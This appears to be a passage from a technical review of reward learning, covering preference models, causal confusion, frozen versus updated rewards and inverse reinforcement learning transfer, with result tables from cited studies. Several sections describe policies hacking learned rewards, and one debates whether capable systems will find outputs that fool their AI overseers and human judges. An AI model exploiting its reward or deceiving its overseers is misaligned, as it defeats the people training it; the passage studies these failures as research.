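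Sometimes the reward model couldn't combine the measurements it was given. A scratch succeeds only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved since the last contact, and doesn't press too hard. The reward model's inputs were enough to work this out, but training on its rewards produced a good policy only when the researchers added an input that directly indicated a successful scratch.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested causal confusion with a simulated robot that had to pick up the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red. A standard preference model ranked 98% of new pairs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 54%, close to chance, when the researchers swapped the colours. The accuracy of a model that worked from camera images fell from 83% to 17%, so it usually favoured the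 wrong cube. Extra comparisons hardly helped the standard methods, because the larger cube was always red in those too.

Adding the reason "the cube is larger" to each comparison did help. One version of their method then reached 82% accuracy after the colour swap, and it also trained more successful policies than standard preference learning. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) fitted one reward to several kinds of feedback (demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops) and report that this made policies more robust to changes in the environment.

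Chance can also affect whether a reward model adopts a misleading feature. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) uses small grid tasks in which an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. Good attempts stop at the goal, so a reward model may learn to reward still water, which an agent can get by stopping anywhere. In a set of 25 runs with standard preference learning, 6 failed. On a version with lava, the average return was 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8, so the average is a poor guide to any single run. Some runs still failed with 900 comparisons, and standard preference learning needed 1,500 to become about as consistent as the researchers' own method.

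### A wrong rule that trained a good policy

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) studied an agent that moves around a grid and earns a reward of 1 for covering a goal square. They fitted a reward model directly to the true reward on an expert's moves, which should be easier than learning from preferences.

The true reward is 1 if the agent covers a goal. Michaud and colleagues measured which pixels affected the reward model's output and suspected that it had learned a different rule, which gives 0 if a goal is visible and 1 if not. The two rules agree as long as there is one goal and the only way to hide it is to stand on it. To test their guess, they edited the images by hand. When they deleted the goal, the model gave about 1, although the agent had not reached a goal. When they added a second goal, the model gave about 0 even though the agent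 covered one of them.

Michaud and colleagues then trained new policies in a grid with two goals. The learned reward was now about 0 on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, instead of 1 and 0. Reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one, and policies trained on the learned reward earned almost as much true reward as policies trained on the true reward, both in this grid and in the original. They point out that this reward would fail if the grid contained an object that deletes all the goals, because the agent would go to the object and earn nothing, but they did not test this case.

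In two Atari games, Michaud and colleagues found that policies trained on learned rewards did much worse than policies trained on the true rewards. Their reward model for Seaquest, a submarine game, relied mainly on the score shown on the screen and could detect a reward from changes in those pixels. In Breakout, the displayed score changes one step too late to be useful, and the reward model tracked the ball instead. Michaud and colleagues trained their reward models with the score visible, then trained policies with it visible or hidden. Christiano and colleagues had blacked out the score in all seven of their games so that reward models couldn't use it.

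| Game | Score on screen | Return with true reward | Return with learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Visible | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | Hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | Visible | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest | Hidden | 934 | 540 |

In Seaquest, hiding the score made the reward model's output much noisier, and the return of the policy trained on that model fell from 712 to 540. But the policy trained on the true reward lost an even larger share of its return, although its reward hadn't changed. The first policy's drop is therefore poor evidence that hiding the score ruined the learned reward.

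### Why do these results differ?

In the grid, the agent could make the goals disappear only by covering them, so it never reached a situation where the wrong rule favoured the wrong action. In Reacher, the arm could spin at speeds far outside the range in the data, where a small error in the weight on speed became decisive.

This doesn't explain why, on Reacher, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched training on the true reward with 700 comparisons, while Tien and colleagues failed with 52,326. One difference is that Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training, so a judge could mark down a bad behaviour soon after it appeared. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, results were poor. In Pong, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly.

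But timing can't be the whole explanation, because performance remained poor when Tien and colleagues ran an extra experiment that added comparisons of the latest policy's behaviour over 50 rounds. Their set-up also differed from that of Christiano and colleagues, who compared short clips instead of whole attempts, averaged the outputs of three reward models, and dropped the penalty for large forces from the true reward. Any of these differences could have made the reward easier to learn, and neither paper tests them one at a time on Reacher against the other's set-up.

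The complexity of the true reward probably matters too. HalfCheetah's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the reward model's inputs. Tien and colleagues found that the learned reward roughly agreed with the true one when trained on 7,140 or more preferences. In Itch Scratching, where the true reward depends on several conditions at once, every reward model without the ready-made indicator failed.

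### Larger reward models and physical robots

These older reward models were tiny. The one in Tien and colleagues' experiments had two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, and took a short list of positions and forces as input. Recent robot experiments use vision-language models with billions of parameters, which score a video of the attempt against a written instruction.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained such models to score simulated attempts. Models that scored progress worked nearly as well as the true reward, while one that only judged success or failure did significantly worse. Across reward models, accuracy on new attempts correlated strongly with the performance of the resulting policy (r = 0.83). This seems to contradict Tien and colleagues, but *RoboReward* included untrained and half-trained reward models, so accuracy varied widely, whereas the three reward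 models in Tien and colleagues' main experiment were all above 92%. Measuring accuracy may identify poor reward models but miss a single exploitable error in a good one. *RoboReward*'s training method also adjusted only the random input to a policy that had already learned from demonstrations, which probably left less room for strange behaviour.

Lee and colleagues then trained a physical robot arm on two tasks, with a person's verdict on each attempt as the trusted reward.

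| Reward | Moving a toy | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Human verdict | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the gap between 80% and 90% is only two trials. The gap between the two learned rewards is much larger, and RoboReward 8B was also more accurate on the researchers' benchmark.

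General-purpose models can work badly as reward functions because policies exploit them. *SOLE-R1* (2026) distinguishes failures in which the policy earns a high learned reward without succeeding from failures in which the reward is too flat or noisy to learn from. When models such as GPT-5 and Gemini provided the reward, most failures were of the first kind. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the learned reward rose during training on a nut-assembly task, but the policy never succeeded.

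A policy can also improve at its task while making one kind of error more often. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They used the same starting policy, algorithm and training budget for each reward, and the simulator checked whether the right drawer had opened. At the start, the robot succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. Training on the simulator's check raised success by 13.9 percentage points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. Training on Robometer, a learned visual reward, raised success by 10.2 points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9.

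Before training, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. The overall figure was higher because most failures were attempts that achieved very little, which are easy to recognise. Wrong-drawer failures scored far above the average attempt, so training made them more common along with the successes. Unlike the spinning arm in Reacher, opening the wrong drawer was already common before training, so keeping the policy close to its starting point would not have prevented it.

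Luo and colleagues applied this reasoning to a second task, stacking a cube of a given colour. From the starting policy's attempts, they predicted which of three arrangements of the cubes would lead the policy to stack the wrong cube more often. The rate of wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and didn't rise in the other two.

The drawer result also held when policies trained in simulation were run on a physical robot. Over 120 trials per reward, policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time, compared with 10.0% for policies trained on the simulator's true reward and 8.3% for the starting policy. The researchers then corrected the reward by redrawing each video with the other drawers in their original positions, so that moving them earned no reward. In simulation, training on the corrected reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer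 failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on the true reward.

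## Can a learned reward be frozen and used to train a new agent?

Researchers who collect judgements throughout training usually test only the resulting policy. The policy's success doesn't prove that the reward model would work for another agent, because each version of the model only had to guide the policy until new judgements corrected the model. A stricter test is to freeze the reward model and train a new agent on it from scratch.

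Developers could use a reward that passed this test to train a larger network, or to try a better learning algorithm, without collecting new judgements. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) argue in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that a method whose reward fails the test has learned a policy rather than a reward. They accept that the failure may not matter to a developer who needs only the original policy.

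### Why does a frozen reward go out of date?

Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 200 words and shorter ones beyond that. A policy starts by writing answers of 50 to 150 words, and the reward model can only fit a straight line between length and reward. People prefer the longer answer in every comparison in this range, so the line slopes upwards. If the developer freezes the reward model at this point, the policy learns to write longer and longer answers. If the developer instead collects new comparisons once answers reach 250 to 350 words, people prefer the shorter answer each time, and a line fitted to those comparisons slopes downwards. With frequent updates, the policy stays near 200 words, although no version of the reward model is accurate at every length.

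The last version of the learned reward may still be useless for training a new agent. If the final comparisons cover answers of 180 to 210 words, the reward again rises with length, and a new agent trained on it without updates will learn to write ever longer answers.

More data from the starting model doesn't solve this. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if a reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, training it on even unlimited comparisons of the starting model's answers generally won't produce the best version for the answers the policy gives later. They partly correct for this by reweighting the old comparisons. If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting model to give each of the two answers, that comparison counts nine times as much. Retraining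 on the weighted comparisons beat standard RLHF on a summarisation task and a chatbot task. But weighting can't supply comparisons that nobody collected, such as those between 300-word answers in the example.

### Frozen rewards in nine Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues trained each agent for 50 million steps, starting from an expert's recorded play. The reward model received 500 comparisons before the main training began and another 6,300 during it. For each of the nine games, they then froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent on it.

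The new agents' reward was fully trained from the first step and never changed. Despite this apparent advantage, they did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward was still being trained. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these games the reward model's score kept rising while the game score collapsed, so the agents had found behaviour that the model scored too highly.

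Some of the loopholes may have arisen because the learned rewards were imprecisely timed. They matched the game score better over 1,000 steps than over 25. A model that rewards an agent for approaching a treasure, instead of for collecting it, can look accurate over a whole game, but it may also reward an agent that repeatedly approaches and retreats.

When the reward was still being trained, the annotator could mark down such behaviour as soon as it became common. Ibarz and colleagues still saw the game score drop for a while as the learned reward rose, especially when labels contained mistakes, but they found persistent reward hacking only with frozen rewards.

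Online correction still left most agents behind those that trained on the game score with the same algorithm:

| Game | Average score with learned reward, updated online | Average score with true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
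| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

The comparison favours the true reward, which scored every step, whereas the labels covered less than 1% of the agent's experience. The labels also don't record how much better one clip is than another, so a clip worth 10 points gets the same label against one worth 11 as against one worth 100.

These labels came from a program that read the game score. Human judges produced better results only in Beamrider, and clearly worse ones in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by letting the ball past and taking an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. They also mislabelled 5–10% of comparisons. Simulated errors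 at that rate did little harm in most games but significant harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

More labels from the same judges wouldn't have removed the preference for hitting the ball, because the new labels would have reflected it too. Human labels arrived about every six hours, or once every 12 rounds of training, while the program supplied labels after every round. Slower correction may explain part of the gap. Each result with human labels comes from a single run.

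### A better agent can leave behind a worse reward

McKinney and colleagues used HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, to test whether the original agent's training affects how useful its reward is later. Each reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons, which a program generated from the true reward over 50 rounds. The researchers varied only the original agent's total training, from one million to eight million steps, or 20,000 to 160,000 steps per round.

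Reward learning was run ten times for each training budget. Each of the ten learned rewards was then frozen and used to train five new agents, for a total of 50 per budget. Larger budgets produced better original agents but worse new ones, even though the number of comparisons stayed the same.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what the comparisons covered. In an example from the eight-million-step budget, most clips showed the robot already running well, while clips from a one-million-step run covered a wider range of skill. A new agent starts with random movements, and a reward model trained on few clips of bad running may not score the slightly better movements above the others. This remains a hypothesis, which could be tested directly by adding clips of bad running to the eight-million-step data and checking whether new agents improve.

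If the hypothesis is right, the new agents could have failed without exploiting the reward, simply because it gave them no useful direction. The Atari agents, in contrast, earned a high learned reward for bad play. The effect was also absent in a small grid where the agent had to reach a corner. There, training the original agent for longer left a learned reward that was further from the true one, by the distance measure that Gleave and colleagues designed, but new agents trained on that reward did no worse.

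A second grid task showed how a reward model's design can matter. A wall with a gap two cells wide separates an inside room from an outside one, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. The original agents mostly stayed there, so the comparisons contained little information about the outside room. A single neural network used as the reward model sometimes gave outside cells very high rewards by accident. Some new agents trained on such a network did much better than the original agents, but nearly as many earned almost nothing.

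When the researchers used the average of five networks as the reward, every new agent did at least as well as its original. Suppose staying inside earns 10, and one network mistakenly gives an outside cell 20 while the other four give it 0. The average is 4, so the agent stays inside. The original agents did about equally well with one network or five, so testing only them would not have revealed the difference. Averaging can't remove a mistake that all five networks share. In language models, such ensembles have reduced reward hacking but not eliminated it.

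### Is an exploitable reward only a problem of sample efficiency?

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research non-profit FAR AI, argues that exploitable reward models threaten most plans for making AI safe. Many of these plans train a main AI system using scores from another, the overseer. The essay holds that all current machine learning systems have inputs that fool them. Because training rewards the main system for anything the overseer scores highly, a capable enough system will find inputs that fool the overseer. Imitating human demonstrations seems less risky to FAR AI because it only pushes the system to match them.

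Critics reply that this describes a frozen overseer, while developers can keep collecting feedback. When the policy finds an exploit, people see it in the policy's outputs and mark it down, and the reward model learns from the correction. The reward model doesn't need to be right about every possible input, only about what the current policy does or might soon do, as with the straight line in the example about answer length. On this view, developers can fix a vulnerable reward model by collecting more labels, and the critics expect sample efficiency to keep improving as models grow.

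The essay accepts that correction seems fairly easy if the exploit doesn't fool people and their feedback arrives in time. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether these conditions will hold for more capable systems.

The critics have to assume that people can recognise the exploit. If the reward model and the human judges both score a false but persuasive answer highly, new labels will reinforce it. The critics also have to assume that no single exploit does irreversible harm. An Atari agent can exploit its reward for an hour without doing harm, but an agent that can plan ahead might find a harmful action and carry it out before anyone has labelled anything like it.

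Corrections must also carry over to similar exploits. Suppose a reward model overrates 20 stylistic tricks, which a chatbot can use in any combination. The developer needs 20 corrections if one per trick is enough, but about a million if every combination needs its own. Defenders of FAR AI's argument worry about the second case, particularly when training has to teach skills that people lack instead of drawing out skills the model already has.

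FAR AI's side has to assume that the policy finds exploits faster than they are corrected, or that the exploits fool the judges, because a policy may never get near most of the exploits that exist. The essay's main example is an attack on KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. But KataGo did not learn from its defeats during the attack, so it resembles a frozen reward more than an updated one. Language reward models are a more relevant example. The essay notes that they still give high scores to gibberish after repeated rounds of feedback, which is why developers add a KL penalty, though critics count the penalty as part of the method.

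Casper and colleagues note that collecting feedback labels too often wastes some of their information, while waiting too long lets the policy learn behaviour that the reward model scores unreliably.

### What happens over repeated rounds of RLHF?

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of feedback on a language model with 410 million parameters. In each round, the latest policy produced pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters chose between them in place of human judges. They trained a much smaller reward model on those choices and used it to train the next policy. The large reward model also served as the oracle reward.

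In the first round, policies that moved far from the starting model got negative oracle scores, but by the fourth round, scores stayed positive at the same distance. Improvement slowed after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained under every variant. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. But using only the latest 1,000 also prevented the collapse, so fresh comparisons helped even when the number of comparisons didn't increase.

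The best results came from discarding the policy after each round and training the starting model again on the improved reward. When the researchers kept training the same policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and didn't recover, even with new comparisons. Wolf and colleagues partly blame a loss of variety in its answers. Casper and colleagues similarly warn that errors are hard to correct with feedback once a policy stops producing diverse alternatives. These results support the critics' claim that fresh feedback repairs the reward, but a policy that had already exploited the reward didn't always recover after the repair.

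The critics have stronger support on sample efficiency. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared frozen and continually updated rewards on a language model with 9 billion parameters. Their best method updated the reward after every 64 comparisons and collected judgements on the pairs of answers for which the outcome was most uncertain. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a frozen reward trained on 200,000. They extrapolate to a thousandfold saving at a million labels.

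Updating the reward wasn't enough to make training stable. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the signal that trains the policy. Their judge was a simulation based on a larger language model, and the same simulation scored the final policies, so the experiment can't show what happens when a policy learns to fool its judges.

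*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared a frozen reward model, an updated one and a written rule on mathematics problems. Both reward models started from the same network, which compared each answer with a reference answer.

| Reward used in training | Llama 3.2 1B, average of five benchmarks | Qwen2.5 1.5B, MATH500 benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.5% | 54.6% |
| Frozen reward model | 24.8% | 29.7% |
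| Updated reward model | 42.7% | 58.1% |
| Written rule | 42.2% | 57.6% |

With the frozen reward model, the training reward jumped to nearly its maximum of 1 after about 120 steps, just as the policy's accuracy collapsed. On a separate test of answer checking, this reward model had been right 89% of the time, compared with 80% for the rule. Updating the reward model prevented the collapse but hardly changed the model's accuracy on that test.

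The corrections in this experiment came from the written rule and a language model, not from people. For each update, the rule picked out a correct answer, and the language model altered it to make a wrong one. The rule rejected many correct answers, but 96% of the answers it accepted were correct, so it was a reliable source of good examples. Where such a rule exists, however, developers can train on it directly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that without an outside check like this, a reward model and a policy that keep adapting to each other can settle on the same shortcuts.

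## Do rewards inferred from demonstrations still work when the environment changes?

A common argument for IRL is that a reward transfers to a changed environment better than a policy does. Arora and Doshi give the example of an agent whose movements become slightly less reliable. Its old policy may be useless, but its goal is the same, so a developer who has inferred the goal can train a new policy for the new conditions.

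This argument is hard to test fairly, because an agent retrained on the inferred reward gets practice in the new environment that the old policy never had. The retrained agent might do better because of that practice alone, even if the inferred reward is mediocre. To measure the quality of the inferred reward, researchers need to compare this agent with one retrained in the same environment on the true reward.

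### Two rewards that agree until a wall moves

Suppose a robot starts in front of two passages that both lead to a charging station. A wall blocks the right-hand passage, so a robot that tries to go right stays where it is. An expert always goes left. With a discount factor of 0.9, both of these rewards explain why:

| Move | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Go left from the start | 0 | 0 |
| Go right from the start | 0 | −0.9 |
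| Go forward from either passage to the station | 10 | 0 |

Reward A is given for reaching the station. Reward B is reward A plus potential shaping, with a potential of 9 at the start, 10 in either passage and 0 at the station. Both make going left the best choice, and no number of demonstrations in this environment would distinguish them.

Now the wall moves to the left-hand passage. A robot retrained on reward A goes right and reaches the station. Reward B still penalizes going right by 0.9 and gives no penalty for going left, so a robot retrained on it pushes left against the wall forever. The penalty made sense when going right wasted a step, but reward B attaches it to the action itself. If the shaping depended on where the robot ended up, bumping into the new wall would incur the 0.9 penalty and going right would incur none.

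Chance creates a similar ambiguity. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two rewards for an action that can lead to either of two states. One reward assigns 1 to the first state and 0.5 to the second, and the other does the reverse. If the two states are equally likely, both rewards average 0.75 and demonstrations can't distinguish them. If the first state becomes 90% likely, the averages are 0.95 and 0.55. The paper proves that none of the standard models of how demonstrators behave can guarantee transfer to arbitrary new dynamics (rules for how actions change the state), although transfer to new starting states is easy to guarantee.

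### How adversarial IRL separates the goal from the route

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method, usually called AIRL, to avoid rewards like B. It trains a policy alongside a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability that a given move came from the expert rather than the policy. The discriminator has the form

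D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

where f is a learned score for the move and π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy chooses action a in state s. Training alternates between the two. The discriminator learns to tell the expert's moves from the policy's, and then the policy trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s).

For example, suppose exp(f) is 0.6 for a move that the policy makes 20% of the time. Then D is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and the reward is log 3, or about 1.1, so the policy learns to make the move more often. At 60%, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0. If training succeeds completely, the policy matches the expert and the discriminator does no better than chance.

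At that point f measures how good each action is compared with the expert's usual behaviour in the training environment. That is much like reward B, and Fu and colleagues warn that it may only encourage an agent to mimic the expert. They therefore split f into two parts:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The first part, g, depends only on the current state, so it can't penalise an action such as going right. The other terms, which use h, have the form of potential shaping and capture the information about the route that the discriminator needs. After training, the developer keeps g as the reward and discards h.

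Fu and colleagues prove that the ideal g equals the true reward plus a constant if actions have predictable results and the true reward also depends only on the state. The proof also requires a condition they call decomposability. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either in one step, and chains of these links must connect all the states.

This condition fails for a robot that must move one square up, down, left or right on a chessboard at every step, because each move takes it to a square of the opposite colour. With γ = 0.9, a learned reward could add 10 on every black square and subtract 9 on every white one. These extra rewards have the same discounted total on every route from a given starting square, so they don't change which route is best. But if a later version of the robot can wait, it may stay on a black square and collect the extra 10 at every step.

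Many robot rewards don't meet the first requirement, because they include a penalty for large motor forces, which depends on the action. Learning a reward that depends only on states can then lower a policy's score even when the environment doesn't change. On HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, AIRL policies scored 1,839.8 when the learned reward could depend on actions and 891.9 when it couldn't.

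### Retraining on the inferred reward

Fu and colleagues first tested transfer in small random environments with 16 states. After they changed the dynamics, a policy trained on a reward that depended only on the state was optimal, while one trained on a reward that also depended on actions was only slightly better than random.

"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (AIRL) tested transfer in a maze whose wall moved after training, so the agent had to go around the other side. Only AIRL with a reward that depended on state alone reached the goal consistently. An earlier adversarial method, GAN-GCL, scored about −40 whether its reward depended on state alone or on both state and action. A policy from GAIL, which imitates the expert without recovering a reward, scored −29.9 in the new maze without retraining.

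The hardest test used Ant, the four-legged walking robot. The researchers inferred a reward from an ant that ran forwards, then disabled and shrank two of its legs. The GAIL policy, which was nearly optimal for the original ant, scored −58.8. A new agent trained on AIRL's state-only reward learned to turn around and crawl with its back legs, and scored 130.3. GAN-GCL rewards failed again, scoring about −44. An agent trained on the true reward scored 315.5, so the AIRL agent reached only 41% of that score.

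Some of that gap may not be due to the missing legs, since the policy trained alongside AIRL's state-only reward scored 1,089.3 on the original ant, or 71% of the expert's 1,537.9.

*f-IRL* (2020) reports that AIRL performed poorly "even after tremendous tuning", with scores near zero on three of four unmodified robots. New agents trained on rewards from the paper's own method reached 82% of the expert's score on the original ant, but on the disabled ant they scored 141.1, compared with 315.5 for agents trained on the true reward. However, the paper's disabled-ant scores for AIRL and the true reward match those of Fu and colleagues to the decimal, which suggests that its authors copied them. If so, the comparison mixes results from two reinforcement learning algorithms.

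*oIRL* (2020) tested AIRL on two other altered ants and also trained agents on the true reward. Gleave and colleagues did the same in the maze.

| Test | Retrained on AIRL reward | Retrained on true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled ant (Fu and colleagues) | 130.3 | 315.5 |
| Amputated ant (*oIRL*) | 134.3 | 335.4 |
| Ant with legs twice as long (*oIRL*) | −11.6 | 142.9 |
| Maze with moved wall (Gleave and colleagues) | −22.7 | −6.6 |
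| Maze with wall in its original place (Gleave and colleagues) | −27.3 | −5.2 |

In the last row, the AIRL reward failed even though the maze had not changed. The policy trained alongside that reward scored −5.4 in the same maze, almost as well as an agent trained on the true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the reward was reasonable for the moves that policy made but not for the moves of an agent starting from scratch. McKinney and colleagues found the same failure with frozen preference rewards. Testing only in the altered maze would have made this failure look like a problem with transfer.

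AIRL's reward may transfer poorly partly because it is learned from demonstrations. A reward learned from preferences scored −5.6 in the original maze and −5.0 in the altered one, about as well as the true reward. But the comparison slightly disadvantages AIRL, because the researchers tuned the preference method and mostly used default settings for AIRL, although they did keep the best of five AIRL runs.

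*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) argues that AIRL's theory is sound and that the problem comes from the reinforcement learning algorithm used with it. It recommends inferring the reward with an on-policy algorithm, which learns only from the current policy's behaviour, and then retraining with an off-policy one, which reuses older data. Its mathematical argument relies on randomly generated dynamics in which any state can lead to any other, which isn't true of a maze or a walking robot. The choice of algorithm also doesn't easily explain the maze result, because Gleave and colleagues inferred the reward with an on-policy algorithm, and the same algorithm trained good policies on the true reward.

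Even the success on the disabled ant may have depended on details of the test. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a failure to retrain an altered ant with its own version of AIRL, and suggests that the resized legs in the original test may have made walking easier to relearn. But *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that its method came close to an expert's score in all five trials on a similar ant.

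### Which demonstrations make a reward transferable?

Demonstrations from both versions of the two-passage example would rule out reward B, because the expert goes right after the wall moves and B penalises going right. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) prove a more general result for experts who choose better actions more often but sometimes choose worse ones. If two such experts share a reward and act under sufficiently different dynamics, a reward that explains both well enough transfers to any dynamics.

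Earlier theory required only that the dynamics differ, even slightly, in a certain mathematical sense. This condition is enough when the experts' policies are known perfectly, but not when the number of demonstrations is limited. In a counterexample with two states, the experts want to be in state 1, but they act almost at random because their actions barely affect where they end up. A reward for being in state 0 therefore explains their behaviour nearly as well as the true reward. In a new environment where actions matter, an agent trained on that reward goes to state 0 whenever it can.

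Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour infer rewards from two experts acting in different environments. They measure the difference between the environments as an angle θ, and their bound on regret in a new environment is proportional to 1/sin²(θ/2). All else equal, reducing θ from 90 to 10 degrees makes the bound about 66 times as large. In their simulated grid, one expert acted in a north wind and the other in an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, and the inferred rewards transferred better to a south wind and to a grid with rearranged controls. With only one expert, their guarantee covers only dynamics close to those in the demonstrations.

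Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the algorithm choose where the expert demonstrates. They prove that the regret in a new environment has two parts. More demonstrations in the available environments shrink one part but can't reduce the other, which comes from features of the reward that matter in the new environment but don't affect behaviour in any of the available ones.

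The test used small random environments with 20 states. Each method received 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments and was scored by its worst regret across 1,000 unseen ones. The IRL methods trained a new policy for each environment, while the imitation methods used the same policy in all of them. A perfect reward would score 0.

| Method | Regret × 100, evenly varied set | Regret × 100, unevenly varied set |
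|---|---|---|
| Imitation, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Robust imitation, several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, most informative environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |

When the demonstrations came from one environment, inferring a reward and retraining on it did worse than copying the expert. This contradicts the usual argument for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), at least for rewards with no restriction on their form. When the demonstrations came from several environments, IRL did better than the imitation methods, and choosing the environments helped most when some were much more informative than others.

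An environment can be informative even when the expert fails in it. In a separate test with 100 mazes, the algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that all the squares it could reach were equally rewarding. With mazes chosen this way, Villin and colleagues needed 20 demonstrations to match the result of 100 demonstrations taken from each maze in turn.

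### Changed bodies and unfamiliar objects

Demonstrations from several people with different habits can also help. In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) give the example of a grid with several routes to the same corner, where most experts take the same route. Standard IRL pools the demonstrations and tends to reward that popular route. Their method keeps each group of experts separate and adds a penalty whenever rescaling the reward would explain one group better. This favours features that explain all the groups, such as getting closer to the corner.

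They applied the penalty to AIRL on five simulated robots, using ten demonstrations each. They then randomly altered the robots' body masses and trained new agents from scratch on the frozen rewards. These are the average true rewards:

| Robot | Expert | AIRL | AIRL with smoothness penalty | AIRL with invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,168 | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker2d | 3,565 | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
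| Hopper | 3,120 | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,341 | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,774 | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

The invariance penalty improved every score, but on three robots an ordinary penalty that keeps the discriminator's output smooth achieved most of the gain. Ovinnikov and colleagues tuned the strength of the penalties separately for each robot, which they describe as the method's main limitation. Several scores exceeded the expert's, but no agent retrained on the true reward with the altered masses, so these scores don't show that the learned rewards were better than the true one. The altered masses also may not have caused plain AIRL's failures, since AIRL rewards had failed in an unchanged maze.

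New objects raise a different problem because the goal can be unclear even when the physics is the same. Someone who shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush might want it to pack art supplies, painting supplies or only paintbrushes. More demonstrations with the same paintbrush won't show which, just as more comparisons didn't help the preference models that confused a cube's size with its colour.

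*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to apply the reward inferred from demonstrations to new objects, without changing that reward. The model compares the demonstrations with movements the person didn't prefer and infers a likely intention, such as "pack art supplies". When the robot encounters modelling clay, the model assesses whether clay serves that intention. The robot then scores the clay as if it were the paintbrush if it does, or as an irrelevant object if it doesn't.

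Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 unseen objects. They measured how often the learned reward was higher for the preferred of two movements. GIFT beat the next-best method by about 7% on two simpler tasks and 20% on two harder ones. The other methods matched objects by appearance, by the similarity of their descriptions, or with a language model that was not given the intention. Appearance and wording were often misleading. For example, a toothbrush resembles a paintbrush more than clay does.

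A physical robot arm also favoured packing the clay when it chose from a small set of movements. But none of these tests included an agent with a specified reward, and the researchers gave the language model written descriptions of the objects instead of having it recognise them. The tests scored ready-made movements rather than training a policy to maximise the reward, so they don't show whether a policy could exploit objects that the language model misjudges.

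## What happens when language models are optimised hard against preference models?

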